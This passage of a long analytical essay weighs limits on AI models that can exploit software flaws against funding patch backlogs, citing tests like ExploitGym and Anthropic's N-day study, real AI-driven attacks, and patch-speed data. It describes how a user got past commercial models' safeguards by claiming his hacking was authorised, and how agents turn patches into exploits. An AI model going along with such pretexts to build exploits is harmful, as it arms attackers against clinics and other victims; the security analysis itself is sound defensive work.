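
Safeguards on commercial models can fail too. Uren describes a man in Addis Ababa with modest skills who used two commercial models to hack at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged ten violations of their rules. The man had told them his work was authorised, and Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate testing from crime without knowing the user's intent. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and would rather tighten security everywhere. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University agree in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that limits "can only ever be a temporary solution".

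Ee and Kraprayoon accept that the limits are temporary, and compare them to a quarantine. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, but too few of its elderly people were vaccinated, and its vaccines were weaker than Western ones. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed. To avoid something similar, Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn AI models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. The tools they list include automated patching and inventories of machines, so they would use some of the time that managed access provides to clear known flaws.

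Time alone has not been enough in the past. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI-driven attacks. Schneier (2026) notes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that experts had been recommending the agencies' measures for years, and points to a 1998 congressional hearing on weak government computer security.

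It is also hard to tell how much the limits on Mythos achieved. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier view that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released the model's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month with little visible harm. After a run of critical disclosures in October, including the PHP flaws, he largely stood by that view but was "nervous about it". The lack of visible harm could mean that the limits were unnecessary, or that defenders had used the extra months to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited.

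### Choosing what to fund first

Money spent on clearing the backlog might prevent more harm if spent on other defences, depending on what an organisation has already done. This claim is more plausible than saying the backlog doesn't matter, which would be true only if attackers could switch to new flaws or stolen passwords without spending more time or money. None of these writers argues that it doesn't matter, and Carlini and colleagues, who documented many new flaws, tell owners to install security updates faster and automate them where possible.

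Suppose a group of clinics expects ten break-ins over the next few years: six through stolen passwords, three through known flaws and one through a new flaw. With $50,000 it could either improve its logins and prevent four of the six, or install patches and prevent two of the three. It should improve its logins first. It should then spend a second $50,000 on patches, because further login improvements could prevent at most two more break-ins, and probably fewer, since the easy improvements are done. The example leaves out attackers who fail with a password and then try a known flaw. If many do, improving logins alone prevents fewer than four break-ins, and the clinics need both defences sooner.

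Backups and practice in restoring systems help however the attacker gets in, so they are a sensible choice for a clinic that can't tell which threat is largest. Ji and Lohn likewise want leaders to test how systems perform under attack and to shorten recovery times.

Managed access doesn't draw on the clinics' $50,000, because AI companies bear much of its cost in delayed sales. A government could ask for limits on a model and help clinics patch at the same time. But both take up officials' attention, and Ji and Lohn complain that the US government has reacted to individual model releases while cutting resources at CISA.

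## What AI agents can do with known vulnerabilities

Keeping the strongest models from attackers is worthwhile only if those models would let attackers do something they can't already do. The choice between clearing the backlog early and patching selectively depends on whether AI will lead attackers to use flaws they now ignore. The case for replacing old systems depends less on what AI can do. An unsupported firewall needs replacing either way, although a replacement due in 2030 may come too late if agents can already attack the old system.

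### Anthropic's test on recent patches

The most detailed evidence on speed and cost comes from the N-day study that Xiao and colleagues published at Anthropic in June 2026. They gave Anthropic's models patches for Firefox and Windows and had the models attack unpatched copies of the software. They recorded a crash when a model made the software fail by triggering the flaw that the patch fixes, and an exploit only when the model gained access that the software should have denied it.

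The Firefox test used 18 patches to the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. Each model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the program, but no internet connection and no description of the flaw. Mythos produced crashes for 14 of the 18 patches, the first in about 12 minutes. It then built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8, a generally available model, produced crashes for 11 patches and built two exploits.

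Mozilla puts a fix into its public source code before it ships the new version of Firefox, and for these patches the median wait was 19 days. An attacker who ran Mythos on the day the first of these fixes appeared would have had an exploit 18 days before users could install the patched version. Only Mozilla can close that gap, because users can't install a patch before it ships. Mozilla now ships small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

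Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Xiao and colleagues tested models on 21 patches from January and February 2026 for flaws in the Windows kernel. Mythos produced crashes for 18 of them, the first in 31 minutes and all within six hours. The crashes cost about $2,200 in total, or roughly $120 each. Mythos also produced eight exploits, which cost about $2,000 each, and the slowest took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). No other model produced a Windows exploit, though Opus 4.8 produced crashes for 15 of the 21 patches.

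Some press reports mixed up the two results. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* said Mythos had developed exploits for 18 of the Windows flaws, the first in 31 minutes, but those are the figures for crashes. Axios gave both counts correctly but called the 31-minute crash a "proof-of-concept exploit". Someone who can only crash a Windows machine can interrupt its owner's work but can't take control of the machine. The correct figure for exploits, 8 out of 21, is still high for work that used to take an expert weeks.

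### Flaws that Microsoft thought safe

With each patch, Microsoft publishes a forecast of how likely the flaw is to be exploited. It had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. Mythos triggered crashes using 13 of those 14, but only 5 of the other 7. If it exploited only flaws it could also use to trigger a crash, at least three of its eight exploits were for flaws with the lower ratings. One exploit was for a flaw rated "unlikely".

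Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to change. This is a problem for anyone who uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait. It is also relevant to CISA's table of deadlines. Because an attacker needs a foothold on a machine before using one of these Windows flaws, the table would usually allow an agency to leave an unexploited one on an internal machine until the next major upgrade. But laboratory tests can't show whether criminals would want the access, and 21 flaws are too few to show how badly the ratings perform overall.

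### What the study leaves out

None of the Windows exploits would get an attacker into a machine from outside. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running alone, but an attacker would also have to get past the browser's other protections. The models didn't have to choose victims, reach them over a network or avoid detection, and nobody was defending the test machines. The published times are also the best of three attempts at each flaw.

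Anthropic sells the model, so it has some interest in making the model look powerful and also in looking careful itself. Xiao and colleagues guarded against false successes by rerunning the Windows attacks on fresh machines and checking that they used the intended flaw. The experiment does not establish their claim that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" can now do this work, because experts at Anthropic built the test set-up and prepared the Windows files, and no novices took part.

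### Other tests on published flaws

In 2024, Daniel Kang and his colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4 on a set of only 15 published flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that exploit code for many of the flaws was already online, where an agent with web access could have found it.

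CVE-Bench tests agents on published flaws in web applications, all with severity scores of at least 9.0. A later audit found that one of its original checks, which looked for a particular entry in a database's logs, was not a valid test of success, so *CyberEvolver* (2026) used a corrected version. Older scores on CVE-Bench may not be comparable with newer ones.

*CWE-bench* (2026) makes the more general criticism that many such tests use public CVEs whose fixes may already be in a model's training data, so the model may be remembering an answer instead of working it out. Xiao and colleagues avoided this by choosing Windows flaws from after their models' knowledge cutoffs. For the backlog, though, memory is part of the danger, because a model that remembers a five-year-old flaw from training can help an attacker exploit it at a clinic that hasn't patched it.

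Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, ran a much larger test, with 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. They gave each agent a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but withheld the patch. The agent had one attempt and two hours. With standard defences switched off, the leading models did as follows:

| Model | Exploits out of 898 | Still worked with defences on |
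|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |

No other model exceeded 15. Mythos exploited about 17% of the flaws without defences and 5% with them. The 5% figure is more relevant to a well-configured computer, but it is probably too low, because Wang and colleagues tested the defences only on flaws that an agent had already exploited without them. Mythos was also still finding new exploits when they extended the time limit to six hours. However, some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

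GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt. Including failed attempts, each of its 120 successful exploits cost roughly $260, far less than the $2,000 in Anthropic's Windows test. Much of the difference is probably because GPT-5.5 already had an input that triggered the flaw and faced no defences.

Agents often got in through a flaw other than the one they had been told to use. This happened in 69 of Mythos's 226 break-ins and 90 of GPT-5.5's 210. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes, but a real attacker would. Fixing one notorious flaw in a program that is years out of date may leave an agent plenty of others to try. Updating the whole program would remove many of them at once.

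The same experiment gives some support for limiting access. When the researchers turned OpenAI's usual safety filters back on and used ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though the academic members of the team designed the benchmark.

### How fast the results are improving

These figures go out of date quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to the security vendor Penligent. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports results on challenges that use real software and hardware and may require a model to exploit either a known flaw or a new one. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had solved 14% and 17%.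 Neither solved any of the "elite" challenges.

People disagree about whether defenders should have expected the newest models' ability to exploit flaws. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the large AI companies support, argued in his June 2026 testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, that these models followed a long-standing trend. The research group Epoch AI calls Mythos a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Meserole's examples mostly concern writing software and finding flaws, where progress does look steady, but progress in exploitation looks more sudden. In ExploitGym, Anthropic's February model, Opus 4.6, exploited 15 flaws, and Mythos exploited 157 two months later.

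If AI agents' capabilities improved steadily, a government could forecast the trend and start repairs in time. If they jumped, it would have only the months between a model's first appearance and the spread of similar models to make them.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks using AI have so far been less impressive than the tests. In May 2026, Google reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check exploits for them, according to The Next Web. This is one of the few public examples of an attacker working through known flaws in bulk. People still ran the operation, and building a stock of exploits does not mean the group used them.

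By September, Google had seen attackers use AI agents to plan and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. But Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. In October, the security company TrendAI described three campaigns with autonomous or AI-assisted attacks, one of which used 44 agents against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

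Google changed its assessment on 16 November, after its analysts found a system they named exploit_agent. The system waits for patches to popular web software, drafts exploits for the flaws they fix and runs them without human involvement. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. The comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or government.

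This is the first public case of criminals automating the process that Xiao and colleagues tested. It doesn't show how well the system worked. The same server held tools for guessing passwords, so some of the stolen data may have come from break-ins that didn't exploit unpatched vulnerabilities. Google found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed, so more careful attackers may be running similar systems that nobody has found. Victims can seldom tell whether a person or an agent wrote the exploit.

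A campaign against PaperCut, a maker of print-management software, is better evidence of large-scale harm. Attackers were already using two flaws in PaperCut's servers in late August, before the flaws were disclosed. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the disclosure. Four days after the disclosure, attackers who had apparently also used AI to write exploits hit hundreds of organisations. In one of those break-ins, they gained administrator control of the victim's network within minutes.

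The PaperCut flaws had been public for only four days, and exploit_agent also looks for new patches. Both cases are good reasons to install updates quickly, but they provide little evidence on whether attackers will use AI to go back to flaws from 2019. Google's analysts do think attackers may find it more efficient to use AI to exploit known flaws than to search for new ones.

Attackers are also using more new flaws. Google counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November case in which AI agents used a zero-day to attack a medical imaging application after a day of failed attempts to break in. AI agents have also attacked outside systems during tests by AI developers and government evaluators, which is evidence of what agents can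 do but not of what criminals are doing.

Two weaknesses have limited AI-run attacks so far. First, much of the exploit code that AI writes is bad. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the PHP patches of 21 October, and Otto reports that most did not work. Second, agents that run without restraint leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. This may help a bank with a security team, but not a clinic where nobody reads the logs.

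### How long before anyone can run such a model

The commercial models in these tests normally have safeguards, and their makers can ban users. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the maker can't cut off their access. The adaptation buffer is therefore roughly the time between the release of a leading closed model and that of an open one with similar ability.

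*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made the estimate by matching the best open-weight models with closed models that had similar results and comparing their release dates.

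AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

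The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, one run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos made. Opus 4.6, the model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched, built only one Firefox exploit in Anthropic's study. In July, three months after Mythos appeared, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3. It completed the simulated attack on a weakly defended network in one of ten attempts, but built full exploits for none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The best closed models built full exploits for an average of 20.

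Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's test of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of the tasks early in 2026. Kimi K3 has now solved some too, but the best closed models are still more reliable.

If open models lag by four to seven months, they would match Mythos, which was announced in April 2026, between August and November. Nathan Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos by October, which is within that range, although he was assessing the model broadly and did not repeat AISI's tests. If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra, open models will catch up with it between January and April 2027.

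This lag is much shorter than the 12 to 24 months that Melissa Hathaway reportedly says defenders have. It may be enough for a well-staffed organisation to install existing patches, but not for most large replacement projects. In some cases defenders have even less time, because criminals get past the safeguards on closed models, as the man in Addis Ababa did.

### Whether attackers return to old flaws

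Public evidence shows that AI can turn a new patch into an exploit within hours, and that attackers have started to use it this way. It does not yet show attackers using AI to exploit large numbers of old flaws they previously ignored. Patching the whole backlog of known vulnerabilities makes sense mainly if attackers are going to do that.

The way to find out is to track flaws that have had a patch for more than a year and have no known attacks or public exploit code, and count how many lead to their first confirmed break-in each month. Break-ins are a better measure than attempts because so many AI-written exploits fail. VulnCheck's figures are a rough baseline, although they count any evidence of exploitation and include flaws with public exploit code. By that count, attackers began using flaws more than a year old at about the same rate in the first half of 2026 as in 2025. Almost all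 of that period came before anyone could download a model like GLM-5.3.

If the number rises several-fold in 2027, owners will no longer have a good reason to leave a flaw unpatched just because attackers have ignored it so far. If it stays flat while attackers exploit newly patched flaws within days of the patch's release, owners should put most of their effort into installing new patches faster, and most of the old patches can wait.

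## How much harm clearing the backlog would prevent

The WannaCry attack of 12 May 2017 is a clear case of harm that an existing patch could have prevented. Microsoft had released the patch 59 days earlier. The attack used a flaw in Windows file sharing, so it could spread through a network without anyone's help.

According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry locked staff out of their devices at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other health services, and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported no infection but were disrupted because they shut down systems as a precaution or relied on data from an infected trust. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients had an urgent cancer referral cancelled.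 NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients.

Installing the patch would have prevented most of the infections. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. The health service's IT body had asked trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April to apply the patch. If fewer trusts had been infected, the others would have had less reason to shut anything down, though some might have done so anyway on hearing of a global attack.

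The patch would not have helped machines running Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. About 5% of the NHS's computers and equipment still used XP, including some MRI scanners that only their suppliers could update. Microsoft released an XP patch immediately after the attack, so it could have released one earlier. Trusts could also have isolated these machines. The National Audit Office found that well-managed firewalls would have protected organisations whether or not they had patched.

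WannaCry is close to a best case for patching because it was simpler than most break-ins. It relied on one flaw, most victims could have fixed it, and no human attacker was there to try a stolen password when the exploit failed.

### How attackers get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches in 145 countries between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Verizon's analysis of how attackers got in excludes mistakes and insiders' misuse of their access, leaving about 19,900 breaches. Of these, 31% began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, and 13% began with stolen credentials, down from 22%. Another 16% began with phishing and 6% with pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's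 trust, often over the phone.

Some of this change comes from how Verizon collects and sorts its data. This year it began counting pretexting as a separate route; otherwise, stolen credentials would have stood at 16%. It also gathered more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns. A single campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies adds hundreds of breaches to the total, so the jump from 20% to 31% may exaggerate the trend. The 31% figure itself looks about right. In the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on cases handled by Google's incident-response business Mandiant, exploits accounted for 32% of intrusions in 2025 and were the most common way in for the sixth year running.

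Verizon thinks AI plays a limited part in this. It worked with Anthropic to study 793 people who had misused Anthropic's models for hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. About a third of the help these people sought with getting into networks was for exploiting vulnerabilities. Nearly all the techniques they asked about were well known, and less than 2.5% were rare. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon blames the rise in exploitation more on organisations falling behind with patches than on AI.

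Verizon made a bolder claim in its publicity. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) said that attackers were using AI to cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. This claim fits the tests and attacks of 2026 better than it fits the breaches in the sample, which all happened before Anthropic announced Mythos.

The 31% also includes break-ins through flaws that had no patch at the time, so even installing every available patch immediately could not have prevented the full 31%.

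### Attacks that begin before the patch

Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch is available. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch. In 2018 it came 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck first saw evidence of attacks on 884 flaws in 2025, and that attackers had used 28.96% of them on or before the day their CVE entries were published.

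VulnCheck's figure does not measure quite the same thing as Mandiant's, because a CVE entry can appear before or after the patch. Garrity notes that not every flaw exploited on the day of publication is a zero-day. VulnCheck's share has also fallen since, to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, about the same as in 2024.

Mandiant's average of minus seven days is a poor guide to the value of patching the backlog, because it includes only flaws that attackers have used, and mostly recent ones. The 2023 average covered 138 exploited flaws that had become public that year, 97 of which attackers had first used as zero-days, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. It did not count a 2023 attack on a flaw from 2017, for example.

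A few very early attacks can also pull the mean below zero. Suppose attackers first use three flaws 60 days before the patch and seven others 10 days after it. The mean time from patch to first attack is minus 11 days, yet an owner who installs every patch within a week would fix seven of the ten flaws before attackers first used them.

Each flaw counts once in the average, on the date of its first attack, no matter how many victims come later. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 all began as zero-days. One of them was in Microsoft's SharePoint server software. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used it before the patch and three more afterwards. Patching could have stopped the later groups, even though this flaw counts as a zero-day. The PHP flaws of October 2026 followed a similar course.

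The evidence on ransomware is less encouraging. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 CVEs used in ransomware attacks were discovered because someone was already exploiting them as zero-days. That figure again covers only new flaws, so it doesn't reflect ransomware attacks that used older ones.

### How much attackers still use old flaws

Verizon and Empirical Security, which helps build the EPSS forecasts, checked which flaws in CISA's catalog attackers were still trying to exploit. Of the 1,526 flaws in the catalog in February 2026, sensors had detected attempts on 991 in the previous 12 months. For almost half, the attempts were nearly constant, appearing on 96% of days on average. Four-fifths of this last group had CVE numbers registered before 2024, so owners had had about two years to patch them. This is the best public evidence that old flaws still matter, though, like the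 honeypot data, it counts attempts, not break-ins.

Verizon also estimated how likely attackers are to use a flaw again within the next 30 days, using about 1.4 million observations of roughly 1,000 flaws over six years. That chance falls by about half after 30 days without an attack, halves again by 90 days, and halves once more by around nine months. After about a year without an attack, attackers are no more likely to use the flaw than one they have never used.

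If this pattern lasts, an overworked team can safely leave many old flaws until later, even some in CISA's catalog. Verizon warns that it might not last. The company thinks the pattern exists because attackers can build and maintain only so many exploits at a time, and AI could remove that limit.

Attackers also start exploiting a few flaws years after they become public. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded the first evidence of exploitation for 55 flaws that had been public for more than four years. These made up 11% of all newly exploited flaws, compared with 13% in 2025. An owner who fixes only flaws known to be exploited would have left all 55 open until that evidence appeared. Clearing the backlog would have closed the ones that had a patch, along with tens of thousands of other flaws that attackers have still not exploited.

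### When attackers switch routes

Patching a flaw prevents a break-in only if the attacker doesn't get in some other way. A gang that scans the internet for one flaw will usually move on if a target is patched, and if every target is patched, it has to change its methods. Spies who want a particular ministry's files will try other ways into that ministry.

Phishing offers some evidence that attackers switch methods. As automatic filters improved, email phishing fell from 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while phishing by phone rose to 11%. Kutscher describes phone phishing as replacing email phishing. Some groups now call a company's IT help desk, pretend to be an employee and ask for a password reset, which gets them past a second login step that would have stopped someone with only a stolen password.

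Verizon's larger sample shows much less change. Phishing stayed at 16% of breaches, and pretexting hardly changed from the year before. Mandiant mostly investigates breaches for victims who hire it, so its cases may reflect a few active groups. Even if its figures are typical, attackers who switched from email to phone calls were still deceiving people, which is a smaller change than switching from software exploits to deception.

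Switching from exploits to phone calls also takes attackers more labor, because each call needs a person who can hold a conversation, whereas a scanner can try an exploit on thousands of machines overnight. Patching should therefore deter attackers who depend on volume more than it deters those with a specific target. AI agents that can make convincing calls would shrink this difference.

### A rough calculation

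These figures allow a rough estimate of how many breaches patching would prevent:

prevented share = *V* × *P* × *S*

*V* is the share of breaches that begin with a vulnerability, *P* is the share of those breaches for which a patch was available in time, and *S* is the share of attackers blocked by a patch who don't get in another way. The table is illustrative and assumes that owners install every patch before an attacker arrives.

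| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V*: begins with a vulnerability | 20% | 31% | 38% |
| *P*: patch available in time | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| *S*: attacker does not switch | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **Breaches prevented** | **2%** | **9%** | **27%** |

The middle value of *V* is Verizon's overall figure. The low and high values are the healthcare and manufacturing figures in its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026). The low value of *P* is the share of exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 analysis that attackers first used after the patch was released. It is probably too low, since many victims of a zero-day are also attacked after the patch is released. The high value would be right if most victims are attacked through old flaws or in mass attacks on new ones. The values of *S* are guesses because nobody has measured it.

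At the middle estimate of 9%, clearing the backlog would have prevented about 1,850 of the breaches in Verizon's sample. That is a lot for one measure, but more than 90% would still have happened. Better data on routes of entry would not narrow the range much, because moving *V* alone from its low to its high value changes the middle estimate from 6% to 11%. Doing the same with *P* changes it from 5% to 14%, and with *S* from 6% to 15%.

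A one-off campaign to clear the backlog would prevent fewer breaches than the table shows, because *P* includes flaws whose patches came out only a week before the attack. If a third of the preventable breaches used flaws whose patches were more than a year old, installing all of those older patches would prevent about 3% of all breaches in the middle case. Preventing the other 6% would require installing new patches quickly, year after year.

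Other omissions make the estimate too low. It leaves out the intruders patching would stop after they got in by another route, because they need a known flaw to go further. The original way in can also be hidden. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the gang got in through an earlier compromise, often by another group that had passed on its access. Some of those groups may have started with a known flaw, though Mandiant also mentions malicious adverts and fake browser updates.

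AI agents could raise or lower the estimate. *V* would rise if exploits became easier to develop. Faster exploits would leave owners less time to patch, while more attacks on old flaws would raise *P*. Agents that can try a dozen routes in an afternoon would lower *S*. Patching could then prevent more breaches even if it prevented a smaller share of them. For example, if the number of attempted breaches tripled and the prevented share fell from 9% to 6%, patching would prevent twice as many breaches as before.

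### Why half the repairs may not bring half the benefit

The calculation treats every breach as a separate event, but how far a self-spreading attack gets depends on how many other machines are unpatched. Suppose that with no patches installed, each infected machine infects four others before someone disconnects it. If owners patch 80% of machines at random, four out of five of those infections fail, and each infected machine infects 0.8 others on average. An outbreak that starts with 1,000 machines then dies out after reaching about 5,000. If owners patch only 70%, each infected machine infects 1.2 others on average, and the outbreak keeps growing until it runs short of unpatched machines.

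In this simple model, borrowed from the study of epidemics, an outbreak dies out once the patched share is greater than

1 − 1/*R*

where *R* is the number of machines that each infected one would infect if nobody had patched. With an *R* of 4 the threshold is 75%, so the repairs that take the patched share from 70% to 80% prevent far more harm than their number suggests.

But *R* can be very high for computers, because an infected machine may probe thousands of others and keep probing until someone unplugs it. With an *R* of 100, owners would have to patch more than 99% of machines to reach the threshold, and a few neglected networks could sustain the outbreak.

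Patching also slows outbreaks that it can't stop. If 1,000 machines are infected and the number doubles every hour, it passes a million after ten hours. If half of all machines have the patch, the number doubles only every two hours and reaches about 32,000 in the same time. Hours mattered in the 2017 WannaCry attack because, on the first evening, a security researcher activated a "kill-switch" that stopped WannaCry locking devices. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, and NHS England thinks this was partly because the attack reached them earlier in the day.

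A self-spreading AI agent would be harder to contain, because it could look for a second flaw on a machine patched against the first. Agents in the ExploitGym tests often got in through a flaw other than the one they had been given. For a self-spreading agent, the patched share in the model would have to be the share of machines with no flaw the agent could use, which is much harder to raise than the share with one particular patch.

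Patching may do little to protect a company from a targeted attack until every server the attackers can reach and exploit is fixed. If there are 20 such servers, fixing 19 may achieve very little, since a gang needs only one. A national campaign that fixed 95% of flaws everywhere could therefore stop a worm but leave many companies open to an attacker who keeps looking for the remaining flaws. The campaign would prevent more harm by first fixing all the flaws on internet-facing servers than by fixing the same number at random.

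Unpatched machines can also cause harm without infecting anything. Between June and October 2025, Verizon's scans found 45,000 to 50,000 unsupported cellular modems whose control pages anyone on the internet could reach. Attackers use devices like these as relays to hide where an attack comes from. The device's owner may never notice, and the resulting breach appears in someone else's records.

### What data would settle it

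Better records would make *P* much easier to estimate. For each break-in, investigators would need to note which flaw the attacker used, when a patch became available for that product, and when the attacker got in. Sorting victims by how old the patch was at the time of the break-in would show how much harm a one-off clearance could prevent and how much depends on patching new flaws quickly. Verizon's contributors often can't provide that much detail, partly because victims prefer secrecy and partly because investigators can't always work out what happened.

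*S* is harder to measure, because an attack that never happened leaves no record. A government could estimate it by offering patching help to clinics in random order and counting all break-ins over the following year, however the attackers got in. If attackers switched to using passwords, the clinics that got help first would have as many break-ins as the rest.

Such a trial would have to be large. If one clinic in ten suffers a break-in each year and patching prevents a tenth of those break-ins, the researchers would need about 13,500 clinics in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If patching prevents 27% of them, about 1,700 in each group would be enough. The researchers should also record how much harm each break-in does, since one that closes a hospital can do more harm than a hundred that each steal a mailing list.

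Insurers could do a cheaper version using their claims records and scans of customers' networks. But companies that patch promptly are probably also careful about passwords and backups, so simply comparing their claims with those of slower companies would overstate how much harm patching prevents.

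## How fast organisations can patch

The estimate that clearing the backlog would prevent about 9% of breaches assumed that owners install every patch before an attacker arrives. In practice, owners are much slower. Even for flaws that attackers are known to use, organisations at their best fix only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week after detection, according to Verizon figures quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

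Three large datasets measure how long patching takes. Verizon's 2026 breach report covers repairs of flaws in CISA's KEV catalog. The credit rating agency Moody's, in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), used Bitsight's internet scans to study companies and public bodies that issue rated debt. The third is in *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) by Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanners and patching tools and promotes them in the report.

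| | Verizon | Moody's | Qualys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | More than 13,000 | About 9,500 | More than 10,000 |
| Method | Records from security firms, including Qualys | Scans from outside | Scans of customers' machines |
| Period | November 2024 to October 2025 | Two years to February 2026 | 2022 to 2025 |
| Flaws | KEV | About 35% of KEV, plus others visible from outside | KEV |
| Speed | Median of 43 days to fix a flaw fully, up from 32 | Half gone after 87 days for KEV flaws and 107 for others | 63% of critical flaws open after 7 days, up from 56% |
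| Completion | 26% fully fixed, down from 38% | More than a quarter of issuers had a KEV flaw open for over a year | 473 million repairs in 2025, up from 73 million in 2022 |

Moody's published its figures in April and repeated them in October. The October report still used February's data, and Moody's warned that patching times may have changed since (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

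### Why the figures differ

Qualys also reports a median repair time of 9 days, compared with Verizon's 43. Much of the difference comes from what each company counts. Qualys counts every flaw on every machine separately, while Verizon appears to count a flaw as fully fixed only when an organisation has removed it from all its machines. If a company patches half of its 100 affected laptops by day 9 and the last one on day 43, its repair time is 9 days by Qualys's count and 43 by Verizon's. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026) reports that 16% of Verizon's cases were not fixed at all, up from 12%, which leaves 58% partly fixed.

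Qualys states that its median excludes unfinished repairs. Verizon's almost certainly does too, because organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, so a median covering all of them would probably not exist. The 43 days therefore describe only the roughly one quarter of flaws that were fully fixed.

Moody's data include flaws that are still open and cover only internet-facing machines. These are mostly servers and network equipment, which take longer to patch than laptops. In a Qualys analysis of 52 prominent exploited flaws, the median repair took less than 14 days on laptops and other user devices. A flaw in Veeam's backup software took 116 days, and one in Cisco network equipment took 232. Moody's figure of 87 days falls between the laptop and Veeam figures.

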